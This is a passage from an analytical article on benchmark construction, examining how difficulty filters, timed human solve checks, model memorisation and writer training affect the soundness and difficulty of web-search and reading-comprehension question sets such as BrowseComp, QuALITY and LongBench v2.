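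A team that wants to test the constant-chance assumption therefore needs many timed attempts at the same question by solvers of roughly equal skill. Three 30-minute attempts are far too few. For now, the 77% and 41% figures are best read as a rough guide to how often such a check is likely to let through questions it should reject.

### Why the filter collects unsound questions

Because unsound questions pass a difficulty filter more easily than sound ones, their share grows. Suppose that 10% of drafts are unsound and all of these survive, while 40% of the sound drafts survive. Out of 100 drafts, 10 unsound and 36 sound ones remain, so the unsound share has risen to 10 out of 46, or 22%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes for faulty labels in a form that works equally well here:

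unsound share afterwards = unsound share before × share of unsound items that survive ÷ share of all items that survive

The filter has removed only sound questions, so the number of unsound ones is unchanged, but their share of the remaining questions grows as the filter removes more.

This calculation depends heavily on how well writers judge difficulty. If the sound drafts all have a two-hour solve rate of 30%, 77% of them pass in the three-solver model, and the unsound share rises only from 10% to 13%. If their solve rate is 70%, the unsound share rises to 22%, and with eight solvers it would rise to 55%. Training writers to produce questions near the target therefore also improves soundness, provided they don't reach the target by making their clues vague.

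Guo measured the effect with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so researchers can run almost any filter on them and count the wrong labels that remain. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all get wrong, 61% of the original labels are wrong. Each time a filter halves the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4.

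These results also show that it is too strong to assume every unsound item survives. Guo's figures imply that only about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A classifier can give the same wrong label, perhaps because the object looks similar. Someone solving a search question may guess the reference answer from incomplete clues, or find the one of two valid answers that the writer had in mind. If only 80% of unsound questions survived in the earlier example, they would make up 18% of the final set instead of 22%. The screen's effect on that share depends on whether unsound questions survive more often than sound ones, and by how much.

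A strict filter need not leave a worse benchmark if people check the questions that remain. AdVQA is a set of questions about images that its makers kept because models got them wrong. Guo found that 10.5% of its official answers were disputed, meaning that fewer than half of ten annotators gave them, compared with 19.2% in an ordinary set. Guo had expected AdVQA to have the higher share. Its makers had also removed questions that annotators judged invalid, which may explain the difference, though Guo offered that explanation only after seeing the result.

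*ARCH-B* (2026), an architecture benchmark, tested four models on 2,200 machine-generated questions and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. All four models failed on 147 of these, which the team treats as possibly difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

Developers who need problems for training a model can instead discard the unsolved ones. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and dropped the problems that were never solved, as well as the easiest. This removes many unsound problems, but the paper notes that filtering with a weaker reasoning model would have discarded many difficult ones too. Makers of a hard benchmark need to keep those difficult problems, since the questions nobody has solved yet may be their most valuable.

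They can check soundness separately instead. If verifiers caught 80% of the unsound drafts in the original example and passed every sound one, two unsound questions would remain alongside 36 sound ones, or about 5% of the total. In this simple model, the final share of unsound questions is the same whether the verifiers work before or after the difficulty check. If they work afterwards, they examine 46 questions instead of 100, but the solvers spend time on unsound questions that the verifiers could have removed.

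## Records of timed attempts on finished questions

Few teams report how many questions a timed solve check removed, but Zhou and colleagues do for BrowseComp-ZH. Its ten question writers tried to solve one another's 480 draft questions, spending up to ten minutes on each. They solved 76 (16%), which the team removed as too easy, leaving 404.

All 76 questions had already passed the writer's nine searches on Baidu, Bing and Google, and a trial on GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web access. One likely reason colleagues did better is that the writer checked only whether the answer appeared on the first page of results. A solver can open a page, learn a name from it and search again.

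The difficulty of the other 404 questions is hard to judge, because very different sets of drafts could produce the same 16% solve rate in ten minutes. The paper does not specify how many people attempted each draft. If one person did, and the chance of success was the same in every minute, solvers would answer 16% of the drafts in ten minutes if 87% of people could solve each draft within two hours. The result would be the same if 76 drafts were trivial and the rest nearly impossible.

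The team then used answers from five AI systems to look for valid alternatives to the reference answer. It found more than one valid answer to 115 of the 404 questions (28%), which left 289.

The ten-minute check could not have found these faults. If a solver found a different answer that fitted every clue, the question could still pass as hard because the solver had not found the reference answer. A solver who ran out of time had probably not seen enough candidates to notice that two of them fitted. Solvers were also supposed to confirm that each unsolved question was logical and verifiable, but they apparently rejected none on those grounds, since 76 and 404 add up to 480.

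One question in the final set asks for a well-known television drama. The actress in the second female role entered the industry in 1993, the lead actress's current husband comes from Huzhou, and the lead actor appeared on the Spring Festival Gala "six years later". The answer is *Love of Parents*. A solver needs to find only one drama that fits, but proving that no other does would mean looking up the careers and marriages of the leading actors in every well-known drama. It is unclear when the six years begin, which makes other answers harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully guarantee unique answers.

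The time limit explains little of the 28%. Even if all 76 easy questions were sound, 115 of the original 480 drafts (24%) were ambiguous. Removing the easy questions therefore raised the share by less than five percentage points, and most of the ambiguity must have come from the writing.

### Pairing a timed attempt with an untimed one

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark, had people attempt every question both with and without a time limit. Its multiple-choice questions are about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. For the timed attempts, five people read each question and its four options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Separately, three or five people read the whole text without a time limit, answered the question, and judged whether it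 had a single best answer.

The untimed readers decided whether a question stayed. A majority had to choose the same answer, counting the writer's own, and most readers had to call the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88%) passed. The timed attempts removed no questions and only determined which ones the team labelled hard. These were the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong, and they made up half of the final set.

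When people can't solve a question in 45 seconds, it may require careful reading, or it may have no correct answer. If people with unlimited time agree on an answer, the question is much more likely to be one that requires careful reading. If they disagree, the question is probably faulty, however badly the timed readers did. Zhou and colleagues had no untimed human attempts, so they had to look for faulty questions by examining the answers that AI systems proposed.

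Timed failures are informative only if the solvers are trying. In every set of ten questions, Pang and colleagues included one "catch question" that a reader could answer in 45 seconds, for example by searching for a quotation to see who said it. The timed readers answered 84% of these correctly, compared with 48% of the writers' questions, so most of the readers were evidently trying. BrowseComp-ZH describes no such control.

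The timed readers also improved with practice. Their accuracy on the writers' questions rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search the text, according to Pang and colleagues. Some questions labeled hard early on might not have been labeled hard later. Luck also affects the label. Five people who guess at random among four options produce a correct majority about 10% of the time, while a single guesser is right 25% of the time.

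The hard questions may be slightly less sound than the easy ones. Individual readers judged 92.8% of the hard questions and 95.1% of the easy ones answerable and unambiguous. When new readers attempted a sample of 367 questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the reference answer on 89% of the hard questions and 97% of the easy ones. That gap may come partly from faulty questions and partly from questions that are difficult even for a careful reader.

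Writers received a bonus of $1.20 for each question that most timed readers missed, provided that most untimed readers agreed with the writer's answer and found the question unambiguous. Without the check by untimed readers, a writer could have earned the bonus by writing vague questions.

### Later versions of the pair

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has the same person attempt a question and then check it. Its 503 multiple-choice questions concern documents of 8,000 to two million words. The reviewer can use tools to search the document and may give up after 15 minutes. If the reviewer answers correctly within three minutes, the question goes back to its writer. After answering, the reviewer sees the reference answer and the writer's evidence, and judges whether the answer is objective and correct.

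This costs less than recruiting two groups, and it can catch a wrong reference answer. But a reviewer who has just tried and failed for 15 minutes may be too ready to accept the writer's explanation, whereas the untimed readers in *QuALITY* reached their own answers first. *LongBench v2* checked a sample of 70 questions, found 68 completely correct, and estimated an error rate of about 3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

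*LongBench v2* paid writers 100 yuan for each question that passed review, and another 50 if the reviewer could not solve it in ten minutes and at least two of three models also failed. The bonus had no separate condition for soundness. The guidelines forbid "deliberately difficult and stilted questions" written only to run out the reviewer's time. Bai and colleagues evidently saw that a time limit gives writers a reason to waste the solver's time.

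Among the benchmarks from 2026 that test soundness and difficulty separately, *LiveBrowseComp* doesn't report how many questions were removed, but Lee and colleagues do for their machine-written questions. To be accepted, a question had to be answerable from its source page, and two models with only a search engine both had to fail to answer it. There were 168 rejected candidates, 66 of which at least one of the models had solved. Of the 100 accepted questions, 55 passed on the first attempt and the rest after up to three revisions. An accepted question could still have a second valid answer on another page.

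*MERRIN* (2026), a benchmark whose questions require images, video or audio, limits the number of searches rather than the time. A second annotator splits each question into parts and tries to answer them from text alone, using up to 20 web searches in total. The annotator also searches for each part together with its correct answer, to check whether any text page reveals the answer. This finds shortcuts that an ordinary solver might miss, so it is stricter than a timed attempt, but it provides less information about how long the question would take. After revision, 45.3% of the rejected questions passed in the second round.

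### What models know without searching

Questions that people find hard can be easy for a model to answer from memory. When Aji and colleagues tested the 500 questions written for HyperBrowseComp on seven models without internet access, 121 (24%) were answered correctly by at least one model.

Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, so the team removed only some of the 121 questions. It removed the 54 that two or more models answered correctly. Exactly one model answered each of the other 67 correctly. The team removed 23 of these because their answers were too specific to guess easily, such as a precise measurement, and kept the 44 whose answers were easier to guess, such as a familiar Indonesian city. In total, it removed 77 questions and left 423.

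These numbers depend heavily on which models are tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 68 of the 500 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67, but GLM-4.7 answered only 11. A team that tested its questions only on GLM-4.7 would have estimated that 2% of them could be answered from memory. Only one question was answered by all seven models.

Similar gaps appear after a timed human check. For every question in BrowseComp-ZH, a person had searched for ten minutes without finding the answer, yet OpenAI's o1 answered 29.1% of the questions without browsing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27.3%. A year later, *LiveBrowseComp* reported that Kimi K2.6, also without tools, answered 62% at least once in four tries. The extra tries account for some of the increase, but the questions had still become much easier for models, and there is no reason to think they had become much easier for a person with a search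 engine.

Web access can even make a model worse at these questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of BrowseComp-ZH questions correctly from memory, but only 7.6% when it could search. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode what the model already knew. Searching could hardly lower the score of a person who started with no idea of the answers.

Human and model difficulty agreed better in *QuALITY*. The best model answered 55.4% of all test questions correctly and 46.1% of the hard ones, so the questions that hurried readers got wrong were also harder for the model. People and models both had to find the answer in a text they were given. But on a web-search question, the model may have learned the answer during training, and a timed human attempt can't reveal that.

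People can also do better than models. In the later human evaluation of HyperBrowseComp, people solved six of ten Indonesian questions, with a median time of 35 minutes per attempt, while Gemini 3.7 Flash with web search solved three of the same ten. On the ten Vietnamese questions, people solved six and the model solved seven. Ten questions per language are too few for firm conclusions, but a team that wants questions to be hard for both people and models has to test both.

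### Ten minutes, 30 minutes and longer

| Benchmark | Time limit | Solvers per question | Solvers' pay per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QuALITY* | 45 seconds | Five crowd workers | About $1.80 |
| *LongBench v2* | Too easy if solved within 3 minutes; may give up after 15 | One expert reviewer | 25 yuan (about $3.50), including a check of the answer |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10 minutes | Other writers, number not stated | Not stated |
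| *LiveBrowseComp* | 30 minutes | Three annotators | Up to $14.40 |

The *QuALITY* figure comes from the average pay for a set of ten questions, nine of them by the writers, and excludes platform fees. The paper gives a full cost of $9.10 per question, including writing, both kinds of attempt and discarded questions.

Each time limit implies something about the person whose effort the benchmark is meant to exceed. In *QuALITY*, that person has the text open and wants to avoid reading it. A ten-minute limit on web search suits someone who tries several queries and then gives up. *LiveBrowseComp* describes its questions as ones that "ordinary users cannot solve within roughly 30 minutes", but its solvers are paid annotators. If they search better than ordinary users, the check is stricter than the description suggests. A limit of two hours or more suits someone with a strong reason to find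 the answer, such as a journalist or a lawyer.

Longer time limits quickly become expensive. At the *LiveBrowseComp* wage of $9.60 an hour, a ten-minute attempt costs at most $1.60 and a two-hour attempt at most $19.20. If three people spent two hours on each of the benchmark's 335 questions, it would cost about $19,300, four times as much as with the 30-minute limit.

A team can also split 30 minutes of solving time into three ten-minute attempts by different people. If a question is straightforward but requires reading five long pages, all three might fail in ten minutes, even though any of them could have solved it in 25. A single solver with the full half hour would probably show that it is easy. Three people are more useful when the question has a shortcut that only some of them would notice.

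None of this extra solving time goes toward checking whether the questions are sound. In *QuALITY*, the untimed readers cost more than the timed ones, at about $2.20 per question with three readers and $3.70 with five. They could finish a text and its 20 questions in about an hour. An untimed attempt at a hard web-search question might take days, which is probably why these benchmarks' makers check the evidence and look for rival answers instead.

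## Human solve rates as a test of matched difficulty

Because a timed check sets only a minimum difficulty, *LiveBrowseComp* also tested whether its finished questions were as hard as BrowseComp's. It recruited people who had written none of the new questions. Each person attempted questions from both BrowseComp and the new set, using only web search, and had to work on a question for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The times they took also followed much the same pattern on both sets.

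EvoBrowseComp, HyperBrowseComp and K-BrowseComp tested people only on their own questions, so only LiveBrowseComp allows a direct comparison with BrowseComp. However, its paper doesn't report how many people took part, how the team chose the BrowseComp questions, or whether half of the solvers started with each set.

### What depends on the match

Eleven models with search tools averaged 64% on BrowseComp and 36% on the new questions. The abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the drops in the paper's scores range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0.

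The team attributes the drop to models no longer being able to answer from memory. Without tools, six models answered between 20% and 45% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, the checked subset of BrowseComp, at least once in four tries. On the new questions, no model reached 2%. The team cites the human test as evidence that harder searching did not cause the drop. The team argues that people don't depend on memorised answers the way models do, so their solve rate would have fallen if the new questions were harder.

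Some of the evidence for memory comes from tests of the models alone. When the team removed every supporting document from the search index, the six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. Searching without finding confirmation evidently led them away from answers they already had. In more than half of the models' queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page.

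The team also found a cluster of BrowseComp questions that models finished in very few steps, and this cluster is largely absent from the new set. This is weaker evidence that models were answering from memory, because the 30-minute check had already removed new questions with a quick route to the answer.

### How large a difference the test could miss

The paper does not give the number of attempts. The rounded percentages would fit as few as ten attempts on BrowseComp and 13 on the new set. For solve rates p₁ and p₂, with n independent attempts on each set, the 95% margin on the difference is about

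1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

If people solve 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, with 100 attempts at each set, the margin of error on the difference is 13 points. The true solve rate on the new questions could then be anywhere from 12 points lower than on BrowseComp to 14 points higher. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 650 attempts per set. Roughly 900 of those 1,300 attempts would fail after at least two hours each, and at the team's rate of $9.60 an hour, the failures alone would cost about $17,000.

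In the Rasch model, questions that lowered the human solve rate by 12 points, from 30% to 18%, would lower a model's score from 64% to about 48%. That is more than half of the average drop. Greater difficulty could explain the whole drop only if people solved just 12% or so of the new questions, and even 45 attempts per set would be enough to reject a gap that large. So unless the test was very small, greater difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part of it.

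These calculations treat every attempt as independent. If ten people each attempted the same ten questions, the team would have 100 attempts but only ten questions to represent the other 1,256 in BrowseComp.

Individual solvers also differ. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four people each completed between 60% and 89% of their tasks on the first attempt, though they did not all have the same tasks. Having the same people attempt both sets cancels some of this variation. With only a few people, one solver who knows a lot about software could still shift the result.

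### How much of the drop recall can explain

The paper's own figures allow another check that doesn't rely on human solvers. Suppose a model can recall a share k of the BrowseComp answers, and finds the rest by searching at the same rate s as it does on the new questions. Its BrowseComp score should then be

k + (1 − k) × s

Using the closed-book result for k and the *LiveBrowseComp* score for s gives these predictions:

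| Model | Closed-book (k) | New questions (s) | Predicted BrowseComp score | Actual BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.0% | 60% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 38.3% | 52% | 61.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 31.7% | 49% | 62.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 33.9% | 49% | 68.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 30.5% | 44% | 60.6% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 28.5% | 44% | 59.0% |

Recalled answers account for almost all of the drop for MiniMax M2.5, but only about 45% to 60% of it for the other five models. Even these shares are probably too high, because a question counts as recalled in k if at least one of four tries was right, while the other scores are averages over four tries.

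Partial memory could explain some of the remainder. A model that can't give the answer from memory may still be able to identify the company or festival a clue refers to, which would eliminate much of the search. The new questions may also be harder for models in some way that the human test did not detect.

The test set-up is another possible cause of the drop. Wang and colleagues list scores of 51.4 and 65.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, taken from its developer. *LiveBrowseComp* lists the same scores, although it describes a single set-up for all its models. If some of its older scores also came from developers, part of the drop may reflect a change of software. Many developers' search agents summarise earlier steps to cope with long searches, and *LiveBrowseComp* did not use such methods in its own runs.

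People also have prior knowledge, contrary to the team's assumption. Someone who watched a lot of television in the 1990s has a head start on some BrowseComp questions, but not on one about an obscure film from two months ago. If such knowledge raised the BrowseComp solve rate, the new questions would be slightly easier to search for than the matching solve rates suggest, which would strengthen the team's case.

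Unsound questions could have the opposite effect. If BrowseComp contains more of them, its sound questions are easier for people than the 30% figure implies. The team measured neither effect.

### Equal averages and different obstacles

Two question sets can be equally hard for people on average and still differ in difficulty for models. The topics in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on its six source databases, which cover subjects including software vulnerabilities and sport. GLM 5.1 answered 58.5% of the sports questions but only 18.5% of those on science and technology, while GPT 5.4 scored between 39% and 48% on every topic. Changing the mix of topics would therefore change GLM 5.1's overall score considerably, even if people's solve rate stayed the same.

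The answer to one of the questions is WorkTime, a software product whose name comes from "a term related to the concept of labor". The clues include a health agency whose acronym is also an English question word, a technical report that came out about three years before a solar eclipse, and a Canadian company with a nest-building bird in its name. A person may see at once that the agency is the WHO and then spend an hour looking for the company. A model may identify the company from memory but mix up which date belongs to which clue. An average solve rate doesn't show which parts of a question were hard for people and which were hard for models.

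Lee and colleagues found that human-written questions were harder than AI-written ones for people but easier for GPT-5.5. They divided 60 K-BrowseComp questions among four native Korean speakers, who had one 30-minute attempt at each. People solved one of the 30 human-written questions and eight of the 30 written by an AI agent. If the two sets were equally hard for people, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same human-written questions and 11 of the AI-written ones. It scored 45.67% on the full human-written set and 26% on the full AI-written set.

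GPT-5.5 may have scored lower on the questions that people found easier because the Korean team had kept only machine-written questions that two other models failed. This explanation is simpler than lost memory, which the reasoning in *LiveBrowseComp* would suggest. *LiveBrowseComp* describes no such filter, so this cause probably doesn't apply there. Still, the Korean results show that a model's score can fall by 20 points for reasons that human solve rates don't capture.

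*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), a larger comparison, estimated how hard questions were for models and compared the results with human-based measures of difficulty, including the number of reasoning steps and question length. On most datasets, the correlation was also weak or absent. Those measures are only indirect signs of how hard people find a question, so solve rates might agree better with model difficulty.

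*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles where all three human judgments were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the first group. The researchers looked through those puzzles and found no single reason for its high score.

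### A similar solve rate without trained writers

AI agents wrote the questions in EvoBrowseComp, so it shows what can happen when nobody trains the writers. The six people who attempted the questions solved 24% of the English ones and 20% of the Chinese ones, or 22% overall. If the 600 attempts were independent, the margin of error on the overall figure is about 3 points. Reaching that precision took 936 hours for the 468 failed attempts alone, at two hours each.

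A solve rate between 20% and 30% alone therefore does not show that writers have learned to judge difficulty. The agents reached a similar rate by revising each question at least five times, until it linked at least five pieces of information and had no detectable shortcuts. Wang and colleagues then removed any question that all six of their test models could answer. None of these steps was designed to produce a particular human solve rate.

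The result doesn't show that training writers is useless, or that EvoBrowseComp is as hard as BrowseComp. Its six solvers attempted no BrowseComp questions, so nobody knows whether they would have solved 15% of them or 45%. All six had a master's degree or doctorate and a background in language technology. They had to stop after two hours, whereas *LiveBrowseComp* set two hours as the minimum. They could keep working after a wrong answer until time ran out, which probably raised their solve rate.

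Faulty questions may also have caused some of the failures. If people solved none of the roughly 12% of questions that were unsound, they solved about 25% of the sound ones.

DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B also scored 23 to 28 points lower on EvoBrowseComp's English questions than on BrowseComp. The drop looks similar to the one on *LiveBrowseComp*, but without human attempts on both sets, there is even less basis for saying how much of it comes from the models being unable to answer from memory and how much from the questions being harder.

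Test conditions also had a large effect on scores. Wang and colleagues limited models to 40 tool calls per question. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, with the same questions and the same memory, it scored 34.5%.

### Thirty questions in three languages

Aji and colleagues designed HyperBrowseComp to be extremely difficult and did not try to match a reference benchmark. Native speakers nevertheless solved 15 of the 30 questions they attempted, a higher rate than the *LiveBrowseComp* solvers achieved on BrowseComp. The best model tested on the full benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored only 31.7%, while leading models now score about 90% on BrowseComp. HyperBrowseComp therefore looks easier than BrowseComp for people but much harder for models.

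Differences in people and languages may explain part of this. With 30 questions, the true human solve rate could also be anywhere from 33% to 67%. The type of evidence may matter too, since about 64% of the benchmark's questions require a source other than plain text, such as a video or a photograph. A person who has found the right video can easily notice the colour of a sign in it.

| Language | Solved by people | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Median time | Mean time |
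|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 35 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 58 minutes | 69 minutes |
| All | 15 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 55 minutes | 90 minutes |

The mean time for Thai is higher than the median because of a few very long attempts. The five slowest must have averaged more than four hours, although the recorded times may include breaks.

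It is hard to tell whether the Thai questions were harder or the solving was weaker. The team chose top undergraduates as solvers, from a computer science school for Thai and a business school for the other two languages. If each language had only one or two solvers, differences between individuals could explain the gap. A gap of three questions in ten could also easily be chance.

All the solvers had scored above 90% on an exam that drew on existing datasets for question answering and language inference. Such an exam can exclude careless readers, but it can't distinguish an excellent searcher from an average one if good candidates are expected to get nearly everything right. The datasets also don't test long web searches. The ten-question screen for *LiveBrowseComp* writers tests search skill more directly.

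People gave up on only four questions, so the other 11 failures were wrong answers. Under the rules for EvoBrowseComp, those solvers could have kept searching, and some might have succeeded. The Korean speakers instead ran out of time on 44 of their 51 unsolved questions. A solve rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, but the difference matters to question writers because a wrong answer may mean that a clue was misleading or that a second answer fits, while running out of time suggests that the search was long.

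Only eight of the 30 questions were solved by both people and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and ten were solved by neither. If Aji and colleagues had used the human results to select the hardest 15 questions, Gemini would have solved five of them and eight of the other 15.

### What a human baseline should report

The four studies differ in almost every condition that affects a solve rate:

| Question set | Solvers | Attempts | Time rule | Solved |
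|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveBrowseComp* | Number not stated | Not stated | At least two hours before giving up | 31% |
| BrowseComp, same solvers | Number not stated | Not stated | At least two hours before giving up | 30% |
| EvoBrowseComp | Six | 600 | At most two hours | 22% |
| HyperBrowseComp | Number not stated | 30 | May give up after one hour | 50% |
| K-BrowseComp, human-written | Four | 30 | At most 30 minutes | 3% |
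| K-BrowseComp, machine-written | Same four | 30 | At most 30 minutes | 27% |

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should disclose the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the team recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. These requirements apply equally well to search questions.

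*LiveBrowseComp* does not fully meet the first of these requirements, which matters most for its argument. It describes the tools and the minimum time, but not the number of solvers or their qualifications. Wang and colleagues report most of what the standard requires. Lee and colleagues also explain how they assigned questions, and warn that their sample is too small to rank the two sets precisely.

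All four teams are fairly open by the standards of the field, since they state the time rules for their search benchmarks. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that only 49 included a human baseline. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit.

Short questions make it possible to collect detailed data on human performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which was designed around tasks that people find easy, had four people attempt each of 315 candidate tasks and timed all 1,260 attempts. No one attempted a task they had written or reviewed. A reviewer examined every wrong answer to decide whether the person had made a mistake or the question was faulty. People answered 80.3% correctly, with a median time of 1.5 minutes per task.

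The 136 tasks in the final set have a higher human solve rate, 90.8%, partly because of selection. The team kept only tasks that at least three of the four people had solved, then calculated the rate from the same attempts, so new solvers would probably do slightly worse. For a benchmark of hard questions, selection lowers the measured rate instead. If a team discards every question its solvers answer correctly, their solve rate on the remaining questions is always zero. The *LiveBrowseComp* team avoided this bias by measuring its solve rate with new attempts.

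Four attempts at every question are impractical for a search benchmark if most attempts take two hours. The benchmark can still publish the result and duration of each attempt and the person who made it. *LiveBrowseComp* could do this without further testing, and readers could then calculate the margin of error on its one-point difference.

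## Experiments on selecting and training question writers

A recruit who passes the *LiveBrowseComp* screen may later write good questions because they were already a capable searcher, in which case the screen worked by selection. Or the hours of searching may have changed how the recruit writes, which is training. Selection is easy to mistake for training, because recruits who pass have a higher average solve rate than the whole pool even if nobody learns anything.

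If the screen only selects skilled writers, a shorter test of search skill might work as well, but if it also trains writers, a team that dismisses everyone who fails loses people it has just paid to teach. Separating these two effects requires comparing groups of writers, and most such comparisons come from older work on reading-comprehension questions, when models were much weaker than today's.

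### Feedback from experts and from other writers

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to one of four ways of writing multiple-choice questions. Every worker read short passages and wrote two four-option questions about each.

- The baseline group received instructions with examples of good and bad questions.
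- The justification group also explained, in one to three sentences, how to reach the answer and what made the question hard.
- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and then wrote in three small trial rounds. After each round, three researchers graded at least four questions per person, sent comments and dropped the weakest writers.
- The crowd-feedback group did the same, but after the first round the best 20% of its own writers did the grading.

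The tutorial is the part closest to annotator calibration. Writers saw pairs of questions and chose which was harder, which was less ambiguous, which was more creative and which had more tempting wrong options. In one quiz they saw the correct choices immediately, and the researchers used another to evaluate them. Writers later received feedback that compared their difficulty score with the average and listed their best and worst questions.

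| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept after checking | 1,492 | 1,437 | 1,544 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa | 88.8% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy of UnifiedQA | 93.6% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Agreement among readers (alpha) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Sampled questions with unanimous answers | 71% | 65% | 59% | 58% |
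| RoBERTa on the unanimous questions | 92.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| UnifiedQA on the unanimous questions | 96.2% | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.5% |

RoBERTa and UnifiedQA are language models of the time. Alpha measures agreement and equals 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

Expert feedback produced the hardest questions, but readers also disagreed about these the most. Disagreement can mean that a question is difficult or ambiguous, so Nangia and colleagues concentrate on the questions where everyone gave the same answer. On those, people scored about 99% in every group, and both models did worst on the expert-feedback questions.

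Without that restriction, the benefit is less clear. On all the questions that ten readers answered, UnifiedQA trailed people by 3.3 points in the baseline group and 3.0 points in the expert-feedback group. Feedback made the questions harder for people and for the model by about the same amount. A team that wants questions that are both hard and clear would have to discard 42% of the expert-feedback sample and 29% of the baseline sample.

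The expert-feedback questions also cost more, at $3.76 each, or $4.23 with the researchers' time, compared with $1.75 for the baseline questions. Most of the extra cost was for training, which took six or seven hours per writer, so the difference would matter less in a larger project.

Crowd feedback worked less well, probably because the graders did not agree on what they were grading. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the researchers. Difficulty in that group rose most between the first and second rounds, the only stage that researchers graded.

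Both feedback groups mixed selection with training. The researchers kept the top 60% of writers after the tutorial and the top 80% after each trial round. These cuts alone would have left 31% of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, but only 20% reached the final round, so some presumably left by choice. If writing ability followed a bell curve and the graders could measure it perfectly, keeping the best 31% would raise the average by 1.1 standard deviations without any learning. Comparing the same people's questions from round to round would have given some idea of how much they learned, but the paper does not report this comparison.

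The justification group is a cleaner test because no writers were dropped from it, so it measured only whether explaining questions makes people write harder ones. Explaining did not make the unanimous questions harder. Many writers put little effort into their explanations. In a sample of 100, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial.

### Changing the task

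*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) came closer to isolating a change in what writers do. The researchers screened 155 people with a writing test, kept 121, and divided them into three groups matched on test results. Because selection came first and applied to everyone, it can't explain much of any later difference between the groups.

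The writers read a sentence and wrote one statement that had to be true given that sentence, one that might be true and one that had to be false. One group worked from the basic instructions for five weeks. Linguists studied a second group's work each week and set new constraints, such as a list of banned words that gave away the label, or a small bonus for using none of the words in the original sentence. A third group received the same constraints and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

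By the end, a model trained on similar data scored 87% on the baseline group's examples, 82% on the constraints group's, and 84% on the chat group's. In the first week, before any constraints applied, the model already scored two points lower on the constraints group's examples than on the baseline group's, so the constraints don't account for all of the final five-point gap between those two groups.

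The chatroom nearly doubled the linguists' workload, adding eight to ten hours a week, and had no measurable effect on the examples. Writers may have had little left to ask, since the number of messages fell over the weeks. If expert time is limited, it seems better spent on studying drafts and changing the rules than on chatting with writers.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried four changes to the same writing task in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. Depending on the version, writers received a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, edited a copy of the original sentence, edited a similar sentence, or wrote statements that fitted one sentence but not another like it. Nineteen professional annotators took part, about ten per version, and many worked on several versions. The study therefore tested the design of the task and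 not the selection of people, although writers on the later versions had already received more feedback.

The four new versions were less useful than the original for training models. Each version yielded 8,500 examples, and RoBERTa averaged 72.2 on a set of other language tasks after training on the original, compared with 69.2 to 70.3 after training on the new ones. But the new versions contained fewer clues that gave away the label, which matters more for a benchmark than usefulness in training. A model that saw only the writer's statement, and not the sentence it referred to, guessed the label correctly 57.9% of the time in the original version and between 40.4% and 48.3% of the time in the three new versions that used the same three labels.

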